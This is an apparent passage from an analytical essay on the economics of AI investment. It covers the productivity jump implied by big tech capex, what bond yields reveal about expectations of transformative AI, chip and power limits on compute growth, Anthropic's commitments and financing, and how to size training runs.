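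To measure that growth, Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced what wore out. The five firms then owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion. If m is the multiple by which they want to expand, this money has to cover a year of wear on the old stock, the expansion itself, and three years of wear on the larger stock:

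2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

m = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69

The required return cancels out when the new stock is divided by the old one, so m doesn't depend on it. Other assumptions matter more:

| Change to the calculation | Productivity multiple |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Latest guidance for 2026 | 2.7 |
| Latest guidance for 2026, and no growth in 2027 | 2.5 |
| Capital wears out at 15% a year | 2.2 |
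| Capital stock built up year by year from actual spending | 3.5 |
| Half of 2022 capex had nothing to do with AI and has stayed constant | 4.4 |

The 15% row comes from Wachter and Wachter, who note that about a third of the cost of an AI campus goes on buildings and power equipment that last for decades. The year-by-year row matters because firms spend most of the money in 2026 and 2027, while the formula assumes they did all their expanding in 2024. Equipment bought later has had less time to wear out. A reasonable range is therefore about 2 to 4.

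The central estimate implies that the AI sector's output will rise from about $870 billion a year to $2.34 trillion. That increase of roughly $1.5 trillion is half the $3 trillion that Davidson associates with his wake-up trigger, and a long way from AGI. Wachter and Wachter compare it with a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They value this at $52 trillion a year, equivalent to 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000. To reach that level, the AI sector's output would have to grow by the same factor, about 2.7, roughly three more times.

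So companies don't have to believe in AGI for their budgets to make sense. They may not even need to believe that the whole 2.7-fold jump has happened. In the model, firms that see a good chance of a jump next year buy some of the capital in advance. A past jump of 1.9-fold, plus even odds of another jump next year, would justify the same capital stock. Spending data alone can't separate gains that managers have already seen from gains they are betting on.

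### Three futures from one jump

Wachter and Wachter then consider what could happen after 2027, assuming a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Added GDP by 2030 | AI share of output | Yearly AI capex afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
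| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The GDP figures are calculated from the AI sector's starting share of output, about 3.1%. One jump multiplies the sector's output by 2.7 once capital has adjusted, which adds about 5% to GDP. Two jumps multiply the sector's output by 7.2, and three by 19.5. Even the moderate result is far above Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7% over a decade.

Only the moderate scenario comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability because it represents maximum uncertainty, and they assumed that later jumps would be as large as the first. The weighted average of the three scenarios is a 26% gain in GDP, but that figure mostly reflects those two choices.

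The higher figures also assume that AI output keeps its value however much is produced. The model adds the output of the two sectors together, so the weak links that Jones and Tonetti worry about can't limit the total. With their preferred elasticity of substitution of 0.3, even unlimited output from a sector that starts at 3.1% of the economy would raise GDP by only 1.4%. With Davidson's value, the limit is about 7%. To get near 58%, AI would have to take over many tasks that other sectors do today. Wachter and Wachter treat this as part of the uncertainty about whether further jumps arrive.

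In the moderate scenario, yearly capex falls to about 40% of the 2027 estimate once firms have the capital they want, because they then only need to replace what wears out. This can happen without a crash or a change in what investors expect. Forecasters who extend the current growth in spending into the 2030s are therefore assuming, knowingly or not, further jumps in the amount of capital firms want.

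Wachter and Wachter use the stock market to infer the model's 4% yearly chance of a jump after 2030. The dividend yield on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 1.06% in May 2026. If investors want a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year. If a 2.69-fold jump has probability p each year, average growth is 1.69 × p, so growth of 7% means p is about 4%.

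This is the weakest step in the paper. It attributes all the growth expected across the stock market to jumps in the AI sector. It also leaves out share buybacks, the other main way companies return cash to shareholders. If dividends and buybacks together came to 2.5% of share prices, the implied probability would be closer to 3%.

### A bubble or a race

Managers can all be wrong at the same time. Wachter and Wachter point to the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers turned out to need. If AI is less useful than managers think, the same calculation measures the size of their mistake.

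So far, customers are using what the companies build. According to 龙's report on Oracle's September earnings call, *甲骨文电话会*, 97.9% of the company's AI chips were in use that quarter. When contracts expired, existing customers renewed them or new customers took over the chips, at prices 20% higher, even though most of those chips were at least four years old. If that is typical, the assumption of 25% wear a year is too pessimistic and the spending requires a smaller productivity jump. But high use today doesn't show that customers can keep paying, especially since some of the biggest are AI laboratories that depend on outside funding.

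Shareholders are less convinced than managers. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's shares fell about 7%. Both companies had missed analysts' expectations, and heavy spending had pushed their free cash flow below zero. Microsoft beat expectations, and its shares rose.

A company may also overspend because it hopes to beat its rivals. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz about winner-take-all research races. Each firm invests as if it might capture much of the market, so together they invest more than they would if they cooperated. The five companies are building for many of the same customers, so they can't all win the market share they hope for.

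To test how much this matters, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm, assuming it expects to be the only survivor in 2027. The multiple is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the implied jump is high even when they consider each company on its own.

The check doesn't rule out a race, because a firm that expects to take its rivals' customers wants more capital even if AI never improves. Amazon accounted for $64 billion of the $155 billion the five companies spent in 2022. If it had expected to take over the entire market at its 2022 size, it would have wanted 2.4 times as much capital, more than the 2.0 in the check. The same is true of the other four. In principle, the companies' budgets could therefore reflect only each one's expectation of beating the others. That is hard to believe of all five at once,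 and their order books suggest that the market is growing. Microsoft, for example, had $627 billion of contracted commercial revenue still to come in March 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. But rivalry probably accounts for some of the 2.7.

Companies can spend heavily on AI out of fear as well as ambition. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and some investors worry that AI is hurting the business. Alphabet might sensibly spend a fortune on AI just to protect its existing profits. Its capex would then reflect how much it could lose rather than how much AI will add to the economy.

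Other considerations raise the estimate. The five-firm total leaves out companies such as xAI and CoreWeave, which spent about $41 billion in 2025 together with three smaller firms. Cautious managers may also invest less than they should, and firms with market power may hold back capacity.

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) argues that excessive optimism can leave the economy permanently richer. High share prices encourage companies to build AI capital, which shifts income towards wealthy people who save a large part of it. Their savings eventually lower interest rates, which makes a large capital stock worth keeping. If optimism lasts long enough for capital to pass a threshold, the capital remains even after share prices fall. Otherwise, the economy returns to where it began.

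The threshold may be hard to reach with assets that wear out quickly. Railways are the usual example of a boom that left lasting assets, and American track mileage kept growing until 1916. But if AI capital wears out at 25% a year, less than a third of today's stock will be left after four years. The buildings and power lines will last, but someone will have to keep buying chips.

### What lenders expect

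Bond prices offer a separate test. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AI to transform the world soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would therefore demand a higher rate. A standard approximation is

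real rate = impatience + η × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

where η, as in GATE, measures how quickly extra money loses its value. With η = 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds 8 points to the rate. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds 1 point.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, noting that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. By May 2026, the US government was paying 2.7% above inflation on 30-year bonds. *Proof Pending* (2026), by the asset manager AllianceBernstein, calls long-term yields elevated and takes them as a sign that investors expect AI to raise growth. But explosive growth would imply far higher yields.

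How much we can learn about lenders' expectations from a 30-year interest rate depends on how certain lenders are. In the extreme case, AI makes money worthless, either because everyone has all they want or because nobody is left. If lenders assign a probability q to this happening before the bond matures, they pay a fraction q less for the bond, and its annual yield rises by −ln(1 − q)/30. A 10% probability adds only 0.35 percentage points, which would be almost impossible to notice. A 50% probability adds 2.3 points, so it would fit a yield of 2.7% only if the yield would otherwise have been about 0.4%. A 90% probability adds 7.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with a yield of 2.7%.

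Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory itself, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". In some models, growth brings new kinds of goods rather than more of the old ones, so an extra dollar stays valuable even to rich people and rates need not rise. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds a different complication, which is that households compete to own wealth before AI arrives. In this model, the competition pushes interest rates up well before any breakthrough, while households accept lower returns on productive capital.

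*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how American government bond yields respond to AI news. The July 2026 version uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It compares the changes in yields around these releases with the changes around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates.

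Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields declined clearly with the 17 releases that brought the date forward but did not change significantly with the 13 that pushed it back.

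If the simple theory is right, this means good news about AI makes investors expect lower growth or fewer extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have to reduce expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Over 30 releases that adds up to 1.5 points, which they find surprisingly large. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) calls the cumulative size of the effect a puzzle. He also finds that yields rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

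The study is better evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI than of what they believe about it. More than half the release dates fall in 2025, so the windows around them overlap heavily. Over the longer window of 30 trading days either side, the average decline across all releases is no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The good-news result also loses significance when certain pairs or trios of releases are left out. It is odd, too, that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved consistently around the same releases. News important enough to change interest rates thirty years from now ought to matter to the main supplier of AI chips, although good and bad effects on a share price can cancel out.

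There are also ways in which good AI news could lower yields without lowering expected growth:

- AI may mainly enrich people who own shares. The people who buy government bonds may then expect to have less to spend and save more. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this explanation to a later model by Maresca, whose earlier one had rates rising.
- The wealthy may save much of what they gain from AI and put some of it into bonds, as in Caballero's model.
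- Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, prefer this explanation, but the cost of insuring against a default by the US government did not fall consistently around the releases.

### Why rates can stay low while spending soars

High capex can be consistent with low interest rates. Wachter and Wachter model a long run in which AI dominates the economy and has a 4% chance of a jump each year. Expected annual growth rises by nearly 4 percentage points. If that growth were certain, the risk-free rate would rise by about as much. With their middle value for risk aversion, it rises only from 3.6% to 4.2%, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by 3 points.

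The growth raises bond yields so little because it comes in rare bursts, and people who dislike that uncertainty keep saving. If growth also made government debt safer, American yields could fall by another 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, which would cancel most of the rise.

Interest rates have little effect on capex. An extra $100 of AI capital has to earn $40 a year, most of it to replace chips as they wear out. If rates rose by one percentage point, it would have to earn $41, and companies in the model would want about 4% less capital, which is a very small change compared with a 2.7-fold expansion.

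Chips and bonds also pay off over very different periods. A company that buys chips in 2026 needs to earn most of its money back by about 2030. It can justify the purchase by the work it expects AI to do before then, whatever it thinks about AGI in 2040. Someone who lends to the government for thirty years has to consider what happens by 2040, but can hold a bond yielding 2.7% and still think AGI has a fair chance of arriving by then.

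## What could stop spending from growing?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their computing power about fourfold a year, while the total computing power of new AI chips sold is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, the two companies would use most of the world's AI chips by early 2029, and after that they could grow only as fast as factories make chips. Lenders could force a slowdown earlier if AI revenue disappoints. Long building times also make it hard to match supply to demand.

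Davidson's model represents limits on spending growth by capping the budget for one training run, and GATE does so by adding a cost for fast expansion. The real limits partly offset each other. For example, if chips are scarce, the owners of existing chips can charge more, which makes their debts easier to repay.

### Taking over other people's chips

A laboratory can get more computing power from newly made chips or, more quickly, from chips that someone else was using. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built for its own work, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

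Much of the world's AI compute is still left for the leading laboratories to take over. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using in December 2025, in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. The last column compares this with the roughly 16 million that were probably running worldwide.

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of world compute |
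|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38% |

The world total of running chips is uncertain because nobody knows how long buyers take to install them. The figure of 16 million assumes they take three months. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five laboratories had half of them. Smaller AI companies and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram use some of the rest.

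If a group of laboratories starts with a share s of world compute, its share after t years is

s × (laboratories' yearly growth / world's yearly growth)^t

In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI used those rates to illustrate how two companies could raise their combined share of the world's compute from 20% to about 80% within five years. The world's growth has probably slowed since then. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

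The table takes 80% as the ceiling, since advertising systems and other users will presumably keep some chips.

| Laboratories | Share at end of 2025 | Their growth | World growth | Share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 4× | 3× | early 2031 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 4× | 2.5× | early 2029 |
| All five | 38% | 3× | 2.5× | early 2030 |
| All five | 38% | 4× | 2.5× | mid-2027 |

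The last row is unlikely, because five companies bidding for the same chips can't all quadruple their compute every year for long. It seems reasonable to guess that the two leaders' compute growth will slow around 2029, from about 4-fold a year to 2.5-fold, or from 0.6 orders of magnitude a year to 0.4.

AI companies' largest training runs could keep growing faster than their compute spending for a while. OpenAI's final training runs took only about 7% of its compute spending in 2024, so it could make a run several times bigger without buying more chips.

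### Why chip production can't simply speed up

Growth of 2.5-fold a year already depends on large increases in spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capex by about 70% a year, and the AI chips on sale give 49% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's *Venkat Somala* page. Combined, these rates give 2.5-fold growth (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5).

Once the laboratories run out of chips to take over, fourfold growth would require capex to rise about 2.7-fold every year. If capex were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is about a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

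Companies also can't buy chips that suppliers lack the capacity to make. In 2025 the shortages were in advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and in the fast memory itself, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI found that memory's share of an AI chip's component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% two years later. A shortage at any one supplier can hold up the finished chip, even if the others have spare capacity.

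Still, suppliers can sometimes expand very quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Most of the increase came from shipping about 65% more chips, and the rest came from better chips. Worldwide growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may just reflect Nvidia's customers being between two generations of chips.

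For now, demand is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that the amount of text AI systems could generate was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for it was growing about tenfold. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since January. Customers may want less at higher prices, so we can't treat the tenfold figure as a sales forecast.

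### What the chips have to earn

Suppose a company spends $1 trillion on data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates that about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus goes on computing equipment and one-third on buildings and power. If the equipment lasts T years and investors require a return r, each dollar of it has to bring in

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

a year, as with the repayments on a loan. At the 15% return that Wachter and Wachter assume, equipment that lasts four years has to earn 35 cents a year for every dollar spent. Buildings that last fifteen years have to earn 17 cents. The equipment therefore needs $233 billion a year and the buildings $57 billion. Running costs add about $24 billion, if we scale up the figure of $0.9 billion a year for a one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's cost estimates. The total is about $314 billion a year.

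| Life of the equipment | Yearly revenue needed at a 15% return | At an 8% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $373 billion | $321 billion |
| 4 years | $314 billion | $264 billion |
| 6 years | $257 billion | $207 billion |

This covers only a single year's purchases. A company that spends $1 trillion every year will have four years' worth of equipment running at once, and will need about $1.26 trillion a year to pay for it. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years. But Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that faster chips displace older ones every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth. Oracle got higher prices for its old chips in 2026, which is encouraging, but chips were in short supply at the time.

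The five largest builders will have spent about $2.5 trillion from 2024 to 2027, if the estimate for 2027 is right. At 31.4 cents per dollar, they would need to earn nearly $800 billion from those purchases in 2028. Amazon's warehouses account for some of that sum, and the builders can earn part of it from advertising or ordinary cloud customers.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading laboratories, together spend roughly $90 billion a year on compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Two more years at those rates would bring the total to about $1.1 trillion a year, more than the builders need. If both companies only doubled their spending each year, the total would reach about $360 billion. The investment therefore looks sound if the laboratories keep growing nearly as fast as they have been, but doubtful if their growth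 halves.

### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic's stock market filing of November 2026 shows how a laboratory might meet such bills. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in that quarter and that growth had slowed. Revenue rose about 47% from the second quarter, after more than doubling the quarter before. If it kept rising 47% every quarter, it would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

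Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The charge grew because the company had become more valuable, so the net loss is a poor measure of whether it can pay its bills.

The bills themselves are enormous. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the schedule:

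- Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure.
- About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.
- $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026.
- Anthropic could still get out of about $214 billion, because it can terminate the contracts or because conditions for their start have not been met.
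- Contracts without a fixed price could add $150–175 billion.

The first year's payments are about equal to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Payments then average $116 billion a year through 2030. Compute now takes about 59% of the company's revenue. To keep that share as payments rise, Anthropic would need revenue of almost $200 billion a year, 2.9 times its current rate. Reaching that would take about nine months at the third quarter's growth rate, or almost three years at 10% a quarter.

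Anthropic could therefore meet these commitments, at least until 2030, even if growth were much slower than it has been recently. The danger is that some of the contracts require it to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it, so it couldn't cut costs quickly if customers left. It will also need to sign more contracts to keep quadrupling its compute.

### How much lenders will put up

The cloud companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five largest would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow, or raise money from shareholders.

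The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) puts these companies' bond sales at more than $100 billion in 2025. Reuters reported that the Bank of England expected over $300 billion for 2026. In its stability report that November, the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, and that financing had become so circular and opaque that trouble in one place could spread.

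Companies' own bonds are only part of the borrowing. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes how Meta paid for Hyperion, a two-gigawatt data centre. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion of the roughly $30 billion total cost. The joint venture's bond runs until 2049, but Meta has agreed to rent the site for only four years at a time, starting in 2029. If Meta leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference.

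Meta doesn't have to show the future rent or the guarantee on its balance sheet yet. In return, the venture pays at least one percentage point more in interest than Meta would have paid if it had borrowed directly. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the big cloud companies have about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which don't appear on their balance sheets. Investors who look only at capex and reported debt will underestimate how much these companies owe.

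Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since supplied nearly all of that sum. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which Anthropic leases for five years, and another $15.2 billion for five data centres.

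Most of those lenders had a guarantor. Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors lent $24 billion at 5.75% with Broadcom's guarantee but wanted 8.5% for the $4.5 billion without it, partly because that debt is also repaid last.

This is good evidence that lenders will fund a laboratory with little history of profit, but weaker evidence that they will do so on a much larger scale. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips through 2028. If the cost per gigawatt and the guaranteed share stayed the same, Broadcom would have to guarantee roughly $600 billion of debt. Each further promise makes its guarantee less reassuring, because the fall in demand for AI that would stop Anthropic from paying would also hurt Broadcom.

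*The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) describes how this kind of lending can lead to more lending. A laboratory's promise to rent computing power raises the value of the companies that will supply it. Those companies can then borrow more and build more. If investors begin to doubt the promises, valuations fall and the companies can borrow less, even if nobody has missed a payment.

This happened on a small scale in October 2026. On the day Anthropic told investors about its strong third quarter, American inflation was above forecasts, which raised fears of higher interest rates. Shares in the data-centre company CoreWeave fell 15% and Oracle's fell almost 9%, according to *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支* (吕, 2026). AI companies were still selling more than ever. A longer fall could stop a building programme while customers were still waiting for chips.

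### Building sites and power lines

Chips need buildings and electricity. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for AI training costs about $8.2 billion. American data centres had about 50 gigawatts of capacity when he wrote in March 2026, with another 36 under construction, and developers' plans could add as much as 200 by 2032. Building those 200 gigawatts at the same cost per megawatt would take $8.2 trillion, or about 2.8% of American GDP a year, compared with an average of about 2.4% for railway building from 1865 to 1890.

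Developers are unlikely to finish everything they have announced. Getting permits and a grid connection can take several years, and Van Nieuwerburgh regards electricity as the main constraint on large training sites in many places. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that some of the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, but the Hyperion data center, which lenders funded in 2025, won't open until 2029.

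Long delays force companies to guess future demand when they order capacity, a problem Axios also describes. Suppose demand for computing power grows fourfold a year and a site takes two years to build. A company that orders only what it needs today will have a sixteenth of what it needs when the site opens. If it plans for fourfold annual growth and demand grows only 2.5-fold a year, it will have about 2.6 times what it needs.

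A company with too much capacity won't order more until demand catches up, which would take about a year in this example. Its suppliers' orders would collapse even though AI use was still more than doubling every year. Delays can therefore stop spending suddenly as well as slow its growth. Laboratories can reduce this effect by renting capacity from each other, as Anthropic did from xAI.

The largest single sites will probably hit power limits first. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the growth of training runs had depended mainly on bigger supercomputers. Based on trends at the time, Epoch AI expected the largest supercomputer in 2030 to need 9 gigawatts. Growth has since been faster, and the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months. If that continued from Colossus 2, which has a little under one gigawatt, the largest site in September 2030 would need about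 26 gigawatts. That is half the capacity of all American data centres in early 2026, so it is hard to imagine a single grid connection supplying it. A developer could get around this by spreading a training run across several sites.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* is more optimistic. It summarises a study of AI in 2030, commissioned by Google DeepMind, which examined power and other possible obstacles and concluded that each could be overcome. That conclusion applies to the growth trend at the time of the study, continued to 2030. It is less informative about the faster growth since then, or about the years when laboratories have no more chips to take over.

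### How much would a slowdown matter?

Computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped growing, because each year's money would buy better chips and most of the old ones would still be running. If additions of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year, flat spending would still increase the total about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, assuming no chips were retired. This is why Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029.

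The effect on capabilities depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow ten-thousandfold, which is Davidson's best guess for the distance between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI. The last column is for the case where algorithms improve tenfold a year at today's growth in compute, but their progress slows in proportion when compute growth slows.

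| Yearly growth in compute for the largest run | Algorithms improve 10× a year | Algorithms improve 2× a year | Algorithms slow in step with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2× (recent trend) | 2.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 2.5× (growth in chip production) | 2.9 years | 5.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.5× (flat spending, in the long run) | 3.4 years | 8.4 years | 9.7 years |

If algorithms improve quickly and independently of compute, even a complete halt in spending growth delays progress by only about a year. If researchers need ever bigger experiments to improve algorithms, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, the same halt delays it by more than seven years. The dispute over experiments therefore matters more here than exactly when the chips run out. The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic, because some algorithmic improvements don't need larger runs.

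One warning of a slowdown has already proved false. Early in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and others said they could keep up the growth of reinforcement learning for only another year or two before they ran short of chips. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI took this as a sign that the exceptional progress of 2024 and 2025 could soon slow. But OpenAI's base models improved faster in 2026, though that was at a stage of training that comes before reinforcement learning. Laboratories that run short of one kind of improvement can evidently find others, at least for a time.

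Serving customers could limit the compute available for research before chip production does. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two uses. If its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year and the part that serves customers grew threefold, research compute would double in the first year but grow by only 75% in the second and 21% in the third. OpenAI could turn customers away to protect research, but then it would have less revenue to pay for chips.

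More efficient use of chips would ease the competition for them between running AI agents and doing research. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew only 2.6-fold. At that rate of improvement, a company could run three times as many agents with only 1.7 times as much computing power, leaving most of its new chips for research.

Higher revenue could also delay a slowdown in spending, but not by many years. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $118 billion a year at their latest rates. If that quadrupled every year, it would reach $7.5 trillion in 2029 and $30 trillion in 2030, more than half of what all the world's workers earn. Revenue could grow that much only if AI were already doing a large part of the world's work. Until then, better algorithms are the more plausible way to sustain progress when spending slows.

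## How big and how long should one training run be?

A developer that expects its model to do more work should pay for a bigger training run, because it trains the model once and can then run any number of copies. In practice, final training runs are a small part of compute spending. OpenAI spent about 7% of its 2024 compute budget on them and far more on experiments.

A run also shouldn't last too long, because a rival that starts later gets better chips and better algorithms. In 2025 Epoch AI put the longest sensible run at about nine months. With newer estimates of algorithmic progress, the same calculation gives three to eleven months.

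### Train once, deploy many

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy of the finished model takes only a few dozen. No employer could justify spending as much on one person's education as a laboratory spends on training a model, because the education would produce a single worker, while the laboratory can run many copies of its model.

Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice as much compute produces more than twice as much work. Let T be the compute that trains a model and I the compute that runs it. Twice as many copies do twice as much work, so output is proportional to I. A better-trained model also needs less computation for the same work. If ten times as much training saves a factor of 10^c in inference, then

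output = constant × I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose c is 1 and a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and another 10²⁶ for inference. Doubling the inference compute doubles the output, and doubling the training compute as well doubles it again, so twice the total compute produces four times the output.

The formula can also be used to divide a fixed amount of compute between training a model and running it over its lifetime. Output is highest when training gets a share c/(1+c), which is half if c is 1 and two-thirds if c is 2. The best size for a training run therefore rises in proportion to total compute. It rises more slowly with the amount of work customers want. With c = 1, if customers want a hundred times as much work, the best run is only ten times as large, since each copy of the better model also gets more done.

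Epoch AI's basic argument leaves out the possibility that more output will push down its price. In the example, revenue still more than doubles as long as the price falls by less than half.

The returns can't increase forever, because producing a word of text must take some computation, and beyond a certain point more training no longer helps with a given task. The trade-off between training and inference also holds only over a few orders of magnitude. This limit matters less than it seems, because a growing developer can expand both together without having to replace one with the other.

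If AI could manufacture chips, increasing returns would strengthen the output loop. In the models that Erdil and Besiroglu use, an economy with constant technology settles into steady growth. But in Epoch AI's toy economy, growth accelerates without new algorithms or chip designs, because each doubling of the chip stock also allows a bigger training run. With half the chips used for training, c = 1 and an initial growth rate of 50% a year, the equations give an infinite stock of chips after about three years. This is not a forecast, because the toy economy reinvests everything it makes and its chips never wear out.

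### Longer computation instead of a bigger run

A developer can also get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer on each task, for example to produce many answers and pick the best. *GATE* represents this as

capability-equivalent compute = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

The inference multiplier is how many times longer the model computes than usual. The parameter m, which plays the same role as c above, is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one order of magnitude of training. Epoch AI puts it between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a model from a run of 10³⁰ FLOP that computes a hundred times longer can do what a model from a run of 10³¹ FLOP does normally:

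10³⁰ × 100^(1/2) = 10³¹

GATE's planner makes this choice separately for each task, so easy work stays cheap.

Which option uses less compute depends on the size of the market. The bigger run takes a one-time extra 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Suppose an AI worker normally uses 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for a human brain. Computing a hundred times longer instead adds about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP per worker every year. The bigger run then uses less compute in total if customers want more than about 3 million worker-years of this work. If m is 1, the model has to compute only ten times longer, and the break-even point rises to 33 million.

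A developer could therefore first offer a new capability at a high price to the few customers who need it most, and train the larger model once demand has grown. But extra inference can't completely replace training. According to *GATE*, most individual techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and inference, and even combinations of techniques can rarely shift more than a few. If a task is too hard for the current model however long it runs, the developer has to train a bigger one.

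### How laboratories divide their compute

OpenAI used about $7 billion of compute in 2024. Its largest final training run that year was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates the cost of that run from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). The middle values give about $400 million, while the low values together give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion.

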